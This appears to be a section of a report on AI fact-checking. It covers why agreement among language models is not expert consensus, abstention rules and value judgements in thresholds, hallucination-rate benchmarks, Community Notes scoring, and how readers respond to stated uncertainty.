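Both figures have limitations. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 were graded "low", so a program that always answered "low" would have scored 48.5 per cent, higher than the classifier. The classifier ranked claims better than chance, but Tayebi Arasteh found that it relied mostly on their wording. The grades are also a rough standard, because most came from ranking individual trials in a database by their estimated risk of bias. The models saw only a sentence about each trial's result, and even an expert could not have recovered the grade from that. None of the models had more than 70 billion parameters, and today's leading models may do much better.

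Models do better when they can read the studies. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) gave four models the full text of 24 papers on whether a virus causes breast cancer, a question on which the evidence conflicts. Three experts also assessed each paper. Ratings from GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano, including those for strength of evidence, were consistent with the experts' ratings, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rated papers more favourably than the experts did. The models were weaker at judging methods and spotting contradictions within a paper. The test did not cover comparing papers with one another, which is also necessary for grading a whole body of evidence.

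### Why agreement among models is not expert consensus

When 20 runs or ten models all return the same verdict, it can still be wrong, so reporting it as a consensus is risky. *Unanimously Wrong* shows this for repeated runs. Qwen3-8B answered each medical question eight times. On one exam, all eight answers matched for 746 questions, and in 100 of those cases (13.4 per cent) they were wrong. On a much harder, expert-level exam, 79 per cent of the unanimous answers were wrong. All eight answers came from one model, so this is closer to asking one doctor the same question eight times than to asking eight doctors.

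Larger models can also give consistent but wrong answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics problems, which 53 students had collected from three OpenAI models. On the science questions, when at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's 50 answers to a question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. The larger model's answers were more consistent but no more accurate. A small follow-up with newer Claude models found similar overconfidence in the strongest of them.

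Searching for opposing evidence exposes some of these errors. Wang, Wang and Yang had Qwen3-8B look for documents that contradicted its unanimous answers and then answer again. Depending on the exam, it changed 14.0 to 26.5 per cent of the wrong answers and 3.3 to 5.5 per cent of the right ones. That difference is useful, but the model kept at least 73 per cent of its wrong answers.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share they both accept is

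*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4 per cent of false claims. Gorbett and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family, which would raise the figure to 9.8 per cent. With their average of 0.26 for models from different families, it would be 8.2 per cent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but cutting each model's error rate to 15 per cent would reduce it to 6.8 per cent, so in this example more accurate models would help more than models from different families.

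Mixing model families had an even smaller measured benefit. Gorbett and colleagues recorded the internal activity of 15 models. With one method, shared acceptance of false claims fell from 9.8 per cent within families to 8.9 per cent across them, but with a second it rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

Developers can catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers by giving both models a claim and its opposite. If both models accept that 61 is less than 72 and also that it is more than 72, they share an error. The check misses cases where both accept only the false statement. On a disputed claim, accepting both versions might also mean that the evidence conflicts, so a fact-checker should look at the studies before treating it as a mistake.

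Adding more models soon stops helping. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors when they estimated rough quantities. Under Clemen and Winkler's formula for human experts, which also applies here, that correlation makes 30 answers worth about 1.65 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

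Voting helps when the models' wrong answers are spread across different options. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) explains that the right answer then wins easily, whereas a popular wrong answer can gain a false majority. A fact-checker with only three or four verdicts leaves little room for wrong answers to spread out. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that at least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 graduate-level science questions. But each question had four options, and 52 models guessing at random would all miss a given question only about once in three million times. Even when at least one model is right, it is hard to know which one to believe.

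Even accurate models don't reproduce the variety of expert opinion. In the study of 24 virus papers, the four models agreed with one another significantly more than the experts did. Their written answers also overlapped more, as scored by GPT-5. Experts tended to notice different things about the same paper, so three together covered more than any one did. Two of the models came from OpenAI and two from Google, which may explain some of the similarity. A fact-checker that polled these models as a panel would have understated how much the experts differed.

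Disagreement among models doesn't measure disagreement among experts either. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) found that leading models with similar overall accuracy gave different answers to 16 to 38 per cent of the questions in a broad multiple-choice test. Those questions have accepted answers, so the models disagreed because they made different mistakes. If seven of ten models return "disputed" for the depression claim, the claim record should list that figure and the models' names under system confidence, while the entry for expert agreement should still come from experts.

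## When to give a verdict, report a dispute or abstain

Whether 70 per cent confidence is enough to publish the "disputed" verdict on the depression claim depends on how much harm a wrong verdict would do compared with no verdict, and on which mistakes the system is likely to make.

### The rule for abstaining

Suppose a right verdict carries no penalty, a wrong one carries a penalty of 1, and an abstention carries a penalty of 0.2 because it leaves the reader without an answer. If the most likely verdict has probability *p* of being right, publishing it has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*. This is no more than the penalty for abstaining only if *p* is at least 0.8, so publishing is worthwhile only above that threshold or at it. The computer scientist C. K. Chow published a rule of this kind in 1970 for pattern-recognition machines.

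The rule works only if the system is well calibrated. If verdicts given at 80 per cent confidence are right only 65 per cent of the time, the average loss is 0.35 per verdict, and the system would have done better to abstain.

The penalty for a wrong verdict can also differ between verdicts. Someone who reads that a herb cures cancer may give up treatment, so a false "supported" could carry a penalty of 4 and a false "refuted" a penalty of 1. The threshold for "supported" then rises to 1 − 0.2/4 = 0.95, while the one for "refuted" stays at 0.8.

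### Why one threshold is not enough

Suppose a system can answer only "supported" or "refuted", and abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold. It might reasonably give a probability of 50 per cent to the disputed claim about two hours of social media a day. It might give the same probability to the claim that AI chat applications make teenagers depressed, for which the DSIT report found no reviews. The system would abstain on both, and changing the threshold would not separate them because their probabilities are equal, although a reader could learn far more about the first.

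A better rule has two steps. The system first works out what kind of uncertainty it faces.

| What the system finds | What it does next | Verdict to consider |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has several readings | Narrows or splits the claim and starts again | None yet |
| The search failed or returned irrelevant pages | Searches again elsewhere | None; abstain if the search keeps failing |
| A thorough search found little relevant evidence | Lists what nobody has studied | Insufficient evidence |
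| Substantial evidence or informed experts point in opposite directions | Shows both sides and their relative size | Disputed |
| The evidence points mostly one way | Adds the evidence certainty | Supported or refuted |

The fact-checker then applies the abstention rule to the verdict it is considering. Abstention means that the system doubts its own work, so readers can take "disputed" as a finding about the science.

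With a threshold of 0.8, the system would still abstain on the depression record, because it is only 70 per cent confident that the claim is disputed. But some mistakes matter less than others. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the right label is "insufficient evidence" and a 10 per cent chance that the claim is settled. Publishing "disputed" when the right label is "insufficient evidence" might carry a penalty of only 0.3, since the reader still learns that the question is open. Calling a settled claim disputed carries the full penalty of 1. The expected penalty for publishing is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.16, which is less than the 0.2 penalty for abstaining. If the 20 and 10 per cent were swapped, the expected penalty would be 0.23 and the system should abstain. The system must therefore estimate a probability for every possible verdict, not only the most likely one.

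The first step, identifying disputed claims, is also the harder one for current software. Most of the set-ups that Usmanova and colleagues tested did this worse than random guessing, so developers should measure how well their own system does it before relying on this rule.

### Choosing the threshold involves values

No experiment can show that the right penalty for an abstention is 0.2. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists face the same problem whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

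Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extended the argument to choices that scientists make long before they accept a conclusion. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver three times between 1978 and 1990 to find out whether dioxin causes cancer, and they counted different numbers of tumours. Anyone who classifies a borderline slide has to risk either missing a tumour or reporting one that isn't there. Fact-checking software contains many such choices, including CoVer's rule that a tie counts as "refuted" and any minimum quality for evidence.

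Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to people who know what is at stake. The same batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for monkeys but not for children, and the scientist who tests it may not know who will receive it. Reporting probabilities suits a fact-checker that publishes a full claim record, because a parent and a legislator can apply different thresholds to the same evidence.

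Rudner had already considered this reply and objected that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct. Katie Steele added a more practical objection in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012): advisers often have to fit their beliefs to a coarse scale. An IPCC author whose probability lies between 60 and 70 per cent has to choose between "likely" and "about as likely as not", and therefore which way to err. Fact-checkers have the same difficulty, since many readers will see only the label.

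Gregor Betz, in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), proposes hedging a statement until nobody could reasonably doubt it. A fact-checker can publish a hedged statement such as "Two large studies conflict" without deciding how harmful a mistake about depression would be, but someone still has to decide that those two studies are good enough to mention.

Other replies accept that thresholds are necessary but deny that each scientist should set their own. Isaac Levi argued in 1960 that scientists commit themselves to their discipline's standards of evidence when they join it. Stephen John (2015) argues in *Inductive Risk and the Contexts of Communication* that scientists who address the public should keep to a fixed, high standard because their listeners have such different interests. A fixed standard would also stop a fact-checker from demanding more evidence for claims it dislikes,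 but a high one delays warnings about real dangers. The most defensible course for a fact-checker is probably to decide in advance how serious each kind of error would be for each type of claim, publish those judgments, and show the probabilities so that readers can disagree.

### Should fact-checkers rule on contested claims at all?

Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler see a more basic problem than the choice of thresholds. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), they argue that fact-checkers assume facts are unambiguous, and so mistake real political disagreement for lying. They object that fact-checkers choose statements without a consistent method, combine several facts into one rating, and rate predictions and causal claims as if someone could look up the answer.

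Two PolitiFact ratings show how a verdict can depend on how literally a claim is read. PolitiFact rated Donald Trump's statement that there were "no guns whatsoever" at the Capitol riot as false, and Joe Biden's statement that people vaccinated against the coronavirus "cannot spread it to you" as half true. One counterexample refutes either statement if it is read literally, but on a loose reading both mean that something is rare. There is a case for rating them differently, because "whatsoever" rules out the loose reading, but a fact-checker that doesn't state which reading it used will look biased to much of its audience.

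Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that Uscinski and Butler had condemned all fact-checking based on selected examples. Many political claims have a clear answer, and she pointed to high agreement between leading American fact-checkers when they judged the same claims. Uscinski answered that year that their agreement doesn't show they are right. He has a point, since fact-checkers can make the same mistakes as each other, just as experts can.

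In *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (2018), Chloe Lim compared PolitiFact with The Washington Post's Fact Checker and found that they agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the middle of the scale. Amazeen's defence therefore holds for claims with a clear answer, while the criticism applies mainly to contested claims.

That argument is stronger against forcing contested claims onto a scale from true to false than against checking them at all. If fact-checkers ignored the depression claim, parents would still hear it from campaigners and technology companies, without the evidence on the other side. A verdict of "disputed" also avoids the assumption that Uscinski and Butler criticise, as long as the fact-checker can tell a real dispute from a manufactured one.

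### False balance and false certainty

A fact-checker creates false balance if it presents experts as evenly split when most of them agree, and false certainty if it presents an open question as settled.

The best-known evidence of false balance comes from climate reporting. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to global warming and the view that natural causes alone explain it. The practice has since declined. McAllister and colleagues (2021) studied 4,856 articles from 2005 to 2019 in five countries and found that about 90 per cent represented the science accurately.

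False balance can mislead people even when they see how many experts are on each side. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), Derek Koehler showed participants how many economists on an expert panel agreed or disagreed with various statements. Participants who also read one comment from each side saw less difference between lopsided and evenly split issues than those who saw only the numbers. A claim record that names one expert on each side could have the same effect, so its layout should prominently show the relative size of the two camps.

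An automated fact-checker risks false certainty when it bases a verdict on a single study, even a highly cited one. John Ioannidis (2005) followed up 45 highly cited medical studies that had reported effective treatments. Later research contradicted seven of them and found weaker effects for another seven. A system that returned "supported" based on each original study alone would have been wrong or too optimistic in almost a third of cases.

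Fact-checkers have also wrongly given verdicts that left no room for doubt. In September 2020 PolitiFact gave its lowest rating, "Pants on Fire", to a claim that the virus behind COVID-19 was made in a laboratory. It withdrew the article in May 2021 because scientists by then disputed the assertion that nobody could have manipulated the virus. The withdrawal did not mean the claim was true.

A system that uses "disputed" more freely will miss fewer real disputes but create more false balance by calling settled claims disputed. Suppose 10 of 100 claims are really disputed, about the share in Climate-FEVER. If a system recognises six of them and wrongly calls 5 per cent of the other 90 disputed, it will return that verdict 10 or 11 times, and more than 40 per cent of those verdicts will be wrong. A system should therefore require more evidence before reporting a dispute when real disputes are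 rarer.

### When a minority view deserves a mention

Wikipedia's editors follow a rule of thumb from its co-founder Jimmy Wales: if a significant minority holds a view, it should be easy to name prominent supporters. Software can apply this rule easily, but it favours famous dissenters over well-informed ones. A stricter test would require a "yes" to each of these questions:

- Do people who study the subject hold the view, and have they published evidence that others can check?
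- Is that evidence still unanswered?
- Would the verdict, or what a reader should do, change if the view were right?

The suggestion that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers would have passed this test in 1984. Few doctors believed it, but Barry Marshall and Robin Warren had published observations of the bacteria in patients, nobody had explained those observations away, and the treatment would change if they were right. The view that the sun explains recent global warming fails the second question, because the IPCC has examined the evidence and rejected that view.

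Christopher Ferguson's view that time on social media predicts almost nothing about mental health passes all three tests, since the Swedish study supports it and nobody has resolved the conflict with the Melbourne one. When a view passes, the fact-checker should report the share of experts who hold it or note that nobody has measured that share. When a view fails but many members of the public believe it, the fact-checker may still need to address it as a misconception, rather than as one side of a dispute.

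### What developers ask of their models

A fact-checker built on a commercial language model also inherits the model developer's rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, organises the company's rules around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This covers the model's confidence more clearly than disagreement among experts.

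Earlier versions of the rules were more detailed. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists separate instructions to express uncertainty and to assume an objective point of view. Under the first, OpenAI ranked a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong one. This ranking fits the abstention rule but doesn't specify how much better each outcome is than the next, so it can't show how sure a model should be before it answers. The second instruction required models to describe significant views fairly, particularly those supported by reliable evidence.

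The 2026 update to OpenAI's Model Spec dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice, but criticised many of the new examples for having obvious answers that teach little about difficult cases, which are common in contested science.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to hold calibrated beliefs based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where these conflict with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. It also asks Claude to give balanced information where informed people disagree, but to avoid false balance and speak plainly where the evidence is clear.

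A model that assesses the evidence itself could catch an official body's mistake before the body corrects it, but it could also overrule the IPCC because it misread a few papers. A fact-checker can limit the damage by storing the model's estimate under claim probability and the official position under expert agreement, and by telling readers when the two conflict.

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed standards for all AI developers. They want AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are false statements that an AI system of the time should have recognised as too likely to be false. Independent institutions would judge which statements qualify. For questions that the evaluators can't settle, they suggest penalising overconfident statements and allowing sufficiently cautious ones. Under this rule, a system could not state as fact that a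 high minimum wage has no effect on employment, but it could say that the effect seems small in most places and that many people read the evidence differently.

This would let a system discuss the depression claim without claiming to settle it. But people also disagree about which questions are unsettled, and a committed campaigner may regard even the cautious version as false. The proposal could also encourage excessive hedging. If cautious statements are never penalised, a system would need complete certainty to justify a firm one, and it might hedge even about whether the Earth is round. Evaluators would therefore have to penalise needless caution too.

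### How often leading models guess

Rules about when to abstain matter little if a model guesses anyway. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, checks for this with a set of difficult factual questions. The original set, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as health, law and science. Models answer from memory, without a search engine, and are told to answer only if confident because abstaining is better than being wrong. Every question has one short, unambiguous answer, so the test measures whether models recognise gaps in their knowledge, not whether they recognise a scientific dispute.

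The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and abstentions. A rate of 50 per cent therefore means that half of those responses were wrong answers, not that half of all the model's answers were wrong.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 50 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol. The newer Astra guessed more often than its predecessor. The rate also varies with reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4 per cent at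 medium effort, against 11 per cent at high effort.

The test also gives each model a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Abstaining scores zero, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50 per cent sure. To match the threshold of 0.8, a wrong answer would have to lose four points for every point a right one gains.

This changes which model looks best. The table uses the penalties from the start of this section, 1 for an error and 0.2 for an abstention, and counts partial answers as abstentions. The figures marked "about" and the last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

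| Model and effort setting | Right answers | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Cost per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | 67 | 12 | 14 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 54 | 4–5 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | 48 | 17 | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 46 | 2 | 12 |

Claude Fable 5.2 answers far more questions correctly than the others and has the best net score, but under these penalties both Gemini models do slightly better because they make fewer errors. Claude Opus 5.5 does slightly worse than a system that never answers, which would have a penalty of 20. Models have still improved a great deal since November 2025, when Jackson and colleagues published the first results. The best net score then was 4.8, and a model that abstained on every question would have ranked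 fourth out of 36.

A fact-checker with a search engine would need to guess less often, and the claims it checks would usually be easier than these questions. The models' instructions also didn't mention that an abstention would be penalized a fifth as much as an error. Opus 5.5 might abstain more often if its instructions included that figure, and a developer can test this on claims with known answers before choosing a model.

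## What makes readers trust a verdict, and how they read stated uncertainty

Readers of a fact-check rarely open the studies behind it. They mostly judge the verdict by trust signals, such as its source, how well it is written and how other users rated it. These signals often help, but each can get stronger without the verdict becoming any more likely to be right.

### What each trust signal tells a reader

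| Trust signal | What it can tell a reader | How it can rise while accuracy does not |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Someone trained in the field supports the verdict | The expert is speaking outside their own field |
| Institutional name | An organisation with a reputation to lose supports the verdict | The software prints "IPCC" or "Cochrane" beside its own estimate |
| Citations | The reader can check the verdict | The list gets longer, but the sources don't support the text or all report one study |
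| Fluent prose | A human writer probably took some care | A language model writes just as smoothly when it is wrong |
| Length | The writer may have considered more evidence | The model adds background or repeats itself |
| User ratings | Other readers found the verdict useful | Readers reward what they already believe, or a campaign organises votes |

Credentials persuade some readers more than others. Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people fictional scientists with impressive academic records (*Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, 2011). People were much more likely to accept a scientist as an expert when his conclusion suited their values. A professor's name beside a verdict on the depression claim might therefore mainly reassure parents who already agree with it.

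Citations are useful only if they support the text, and few readers check. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, 2023) found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences produced by four AI search engines. Answers that seemed more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations. Newer systems are probably better, but readers still have to open a source to see whether it supports the text. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in earlier experiments clicked such links only 10 to 28 per cent of the time.

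Numbers can also serve as a trust signal. When Warren and colleagues removed all source names from the evidence in their experiment, some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign that a source was respectable. A fact-checker that prints "70%" may gain unearned credibility in the same way.

### How far readers overestimate a model's answers

A language model's probabilities often separate its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well, but readers don't see those probabilities. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information fails to reach readers in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In their first experiment, 122 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with its explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

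The table shows how often a right answer received a higher score than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Questions | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

On the multiple-choice questions, readers also thought the models were right more often than they were.

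In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations of different lengths that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Readers were more confident in an answer when the phrase expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

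Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence. They kept only the cases in which a reader happened to see a matching phrase. In those cases, readers' confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Nobody tested this live, and the models are now old, but the change is easy for a developer to try.

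Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. They chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time, and when they chose a different one, they were right less often than the model. Readers who learn that a verdict is doubtful still need the evidence to reach a better answer.

### How Community Notes chooses which notes to show

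Ordinary user ratings favour whatever most raters already believe. Community Notes, the fact-checking feature on the social network X, tries to correct for this. Volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X publishes a note once enough contributors "from different points of view" have rated it helpful. The software infers contributors' points of view from how they rated other notes.

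Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the formula that is still at the centre of the system. It predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n*, where 1 is helpful and 0 is unhelpful:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

The first two terms are the general tendency to rate notes as helpful and this user's generosity. The last term multiplies the user's viewpoint by the note's, and it is positive when the two lean the same way. The note's score is *i*ₙ, the helpfulness that generosity and shared viewpoint don't explain. X requires a score of at least 0.40, along with some other checks.

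Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 10 have a viewpoint of −1, and the first two terms add up to 0.3 for all of them. All 90 rate a note as helpful and all 10 rate it as unhelpful. A note viewpoint of 0.5 and a score of 0.2 fit these ratings exactly, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. That score is too low for the note to be shown, although 90 per cent of raters found it helpful. If 80 per cent of each group rate a second note as helpful, its viewpoint is 0 and its score is 0.5, which is high enough for it to be shown.

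The real software also pulls scores towards zero, so a note needs many ratings as well as good ones. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that this is equivalent to adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. A note with *k* real ratings scores roughly their average, adjusted for raters' generosity and viewpoint, multiplied by *k* / (*k* + 8.97). A note with an adjusted average of 0.5 would score 0.26 after 10 ratings and need 36 in total to reach 0.40.

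Laprevotte found 529,847 notes that had passed every core check except the score. About a third of them had high enough ratings but too few of them. Only about 9 per cent of notes ever appear, on average 26 hours after the post. A post that shows no note may therefore still be false, and may have a note with too few ratings to appear.

### Why "helpful" does not mean "probably true"

The Community Notes score measures acceptance across groups that usually disagree, and no step in its calculation estimates the probability that a claim is true. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) calls what the score measures "perceived helpfulness", which can depend on a note's tone and clarity as well as its accuracy. A note could score well for repeating a misconception that both sides share, or badly for annoying one side even if it is correct.

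The notes can still be accurate. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98 per cent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. But vaccines are heavily studied, and the result doesn't show how the system would handle a claim that researchers disagree about.

*Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that X places all raters and notes on a single scale of viewpoints. If that scale mainly separates left from right, it will not show a dispute between psychologists with the same politics. A note on the depression claim could please raters on both political sides while presenting only the Melbourne study.

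Notes also make readers more certain. In a survey by Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at the company, people who saw a selected note were about 26 per cent less likely to agree with the misleading post and 36 per cent less likely to answer "not sure". Greater certainty is good when a post is false, but "not sure" may be the best answer to a disputed claim.

Organised groups can also try to change the ratings. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a note that reached "helpful" status in about three hours. A Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers then asked its subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and it lost its "helpful" status about a day later. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal worked, but the case shows that a note's rating can fall while its text and evidence stay the same.

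A fact-checker could use this kind of score to check whether readers with different views find an explanation clear and fair. It should record the result under reader trust.

### When an AI fact-checker is unsure

Admitting uncertainty can have unwanted effects. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw only the headlines, some also saw fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, some could choose whether to see them, and others saw fact-checks by people.

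ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and the other two unsure. It did much worse on the true headlines, labeling three true, four false, and 13 unsure.

Participants who had to see ChatGPT's fact-checks became no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Belief rose by 9 percentage points for the two false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about and fell by 13 points for the four true headlines that it wrongly called false. Fact-checks by people widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points.

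The 9-point rise is concerning, but it rests on two headlines, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 16 points. ChatGPT's wording may also have contributed, because its uncertain answers often began by saying that the event was possible, which readers could take as mild support. The comparison with human fact-checks is also uneven, because they differed from ChatGPT's in much more than authorship. They always gave the right verdict, stated it firmly and commented on the publisher's reputation.

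ChatGPT gave unsure verdicts because it lacked information about recent news, and this report counts such verdicts as abstentions. The experiment did not test what happens when a fact-checker explains that scientists disagree. When a system abstains, "This system could not check the claim" would be better wording than "This may be true".

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found in an experiment that people were more likely to move away from an AI system's position when it expressed low confidence than when it expressed moderate or high confidence. A "refuted" verdict given with low confidence could therefore lead some readers to believe the claim. People also misjudged whether the system agreed with them in nearly 10 per cent of cases, so a display should state its verdict before any hedging.

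### Naming the passages that conflict

Readers can't tell where uncertainty comes from if they see only a number or a phrase such as "not sure". *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) presents CLUE, a method meant to fix this by pointing to the passages that agree or conflict.

CLUE first measures how evenly a model spreads its probability across "supports", "refutes" and "neutral". It uses entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is 0.39 for probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 and reaches its maximum of 1.10 when all three are equal. It then uses the model's attention weights, which show which words the model connects, to find pairs of phrases that link the claim to a piece of evidence or one piece of evidence to another. A second model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated, and the first model writes an explanation around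 the three most important pairs. One version of CLUE also shifts the first model's attention toward those phrases as it writes.

For the depression claim, a good explanation might cite the conflicting findings of the Melbourne and Swedish studies. A reader could then look at those two results instead of wondering what "70%" meant.

The real explanations are often less clear. Sun and colleagues checked 150 pairs of phrases by hand and found that 35 contained an incomplete or vague phrase, such as "D" where the text said "vitamin D". To test whether explanations reflect what makes the model uncertain, they also inserted random words into the claim and evidence and checked whether the explanations mentioned the words that changed the model's uncertainty most. On claims from fact-checking websites, the correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect match, rose from around −0.1 with ordinary prompting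 to about 0.1 with the better version of CLUE.

The human study is weaker evidence for CLUE than its percentages make it look. Twelve people ranked explanations for 40 claims, and CLUE came first 67 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the criterion. But each ranking contained two CLUE explanations and one ordinary one, and the figures appear to count a first place for either CLUE version. Random ranking would put one of them first about 67 per cent of the time. The average ranks for overall quality were nearly identical, at 1.91 and 1.93 for the CLUE versions and 1.97 for the ordinary explanations, and the raters seldom agreed.

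Warren and colleagues, some of whom also developed CLUE, ran a larger test with 208 people. Each person saw eight claims, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two pieces of evidence they could open. One group also saw CLUE-style explanations of the uncertainty, another saw explanations of the verdict, and a third saw neither. Participants then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research.

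| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Said they used the evidence | 65% | 71% | 68% |

The groups did not differ to a statistically significant degree in how often they used the verdict, and they trusted the system about equally. People relied on the evidence more than on anything else, and 64 per cent opened both documents for every claim. Putting the evidence on the page probably helped, since few people click on links. But the participants were paid and their only task was to judge the verdict, so ordinary readers would probably open fewer documents.

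The certainty scores were calculated from entropy and were not the probability of either verdict. For a claim about windmills, the display read "False" with a certainty of 31 per cent. Because the system had only two possible verdicts, a reader could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the claim was 69 per cent likely to be true. A fact-checker should convert such a score into a calibrated probability before showing it, or leave it out.

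### Numbers, words and disagreement

Readers tolerate numerical uncertainty fairly well. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some readers saw a figure with a numerical range, while others read that it could be somewhat higher or lower. Both groups noticed the uncertainty. The range reduced trust only slightly, if at all, and the wording reduced it more.

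Words such as "likely" also leave readers to guess how large the uncertainty is. David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's likelihood terms in 24 countries for *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014). People generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, and printing the numerical range beside the term reduced the error.

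These results apply to uncertainty about a quantity, such as an unemployment rate. In *The Effects of Communicating Scientific Uncertainty on Trust and Decision Making in a Public Health Context*, Claudia Schneider and colleagues (2022) instead tested how 6,489 people responded to uncertainty about the quality of evidence. Readers trusted and used information less when a label described the evidence behind it as low or uncertain quality. A "high quality" label made no significant difference compared with no label. If readers treat unlabelled evidence as good, a fact-checker that leaves out a "very low" rating misleads them.

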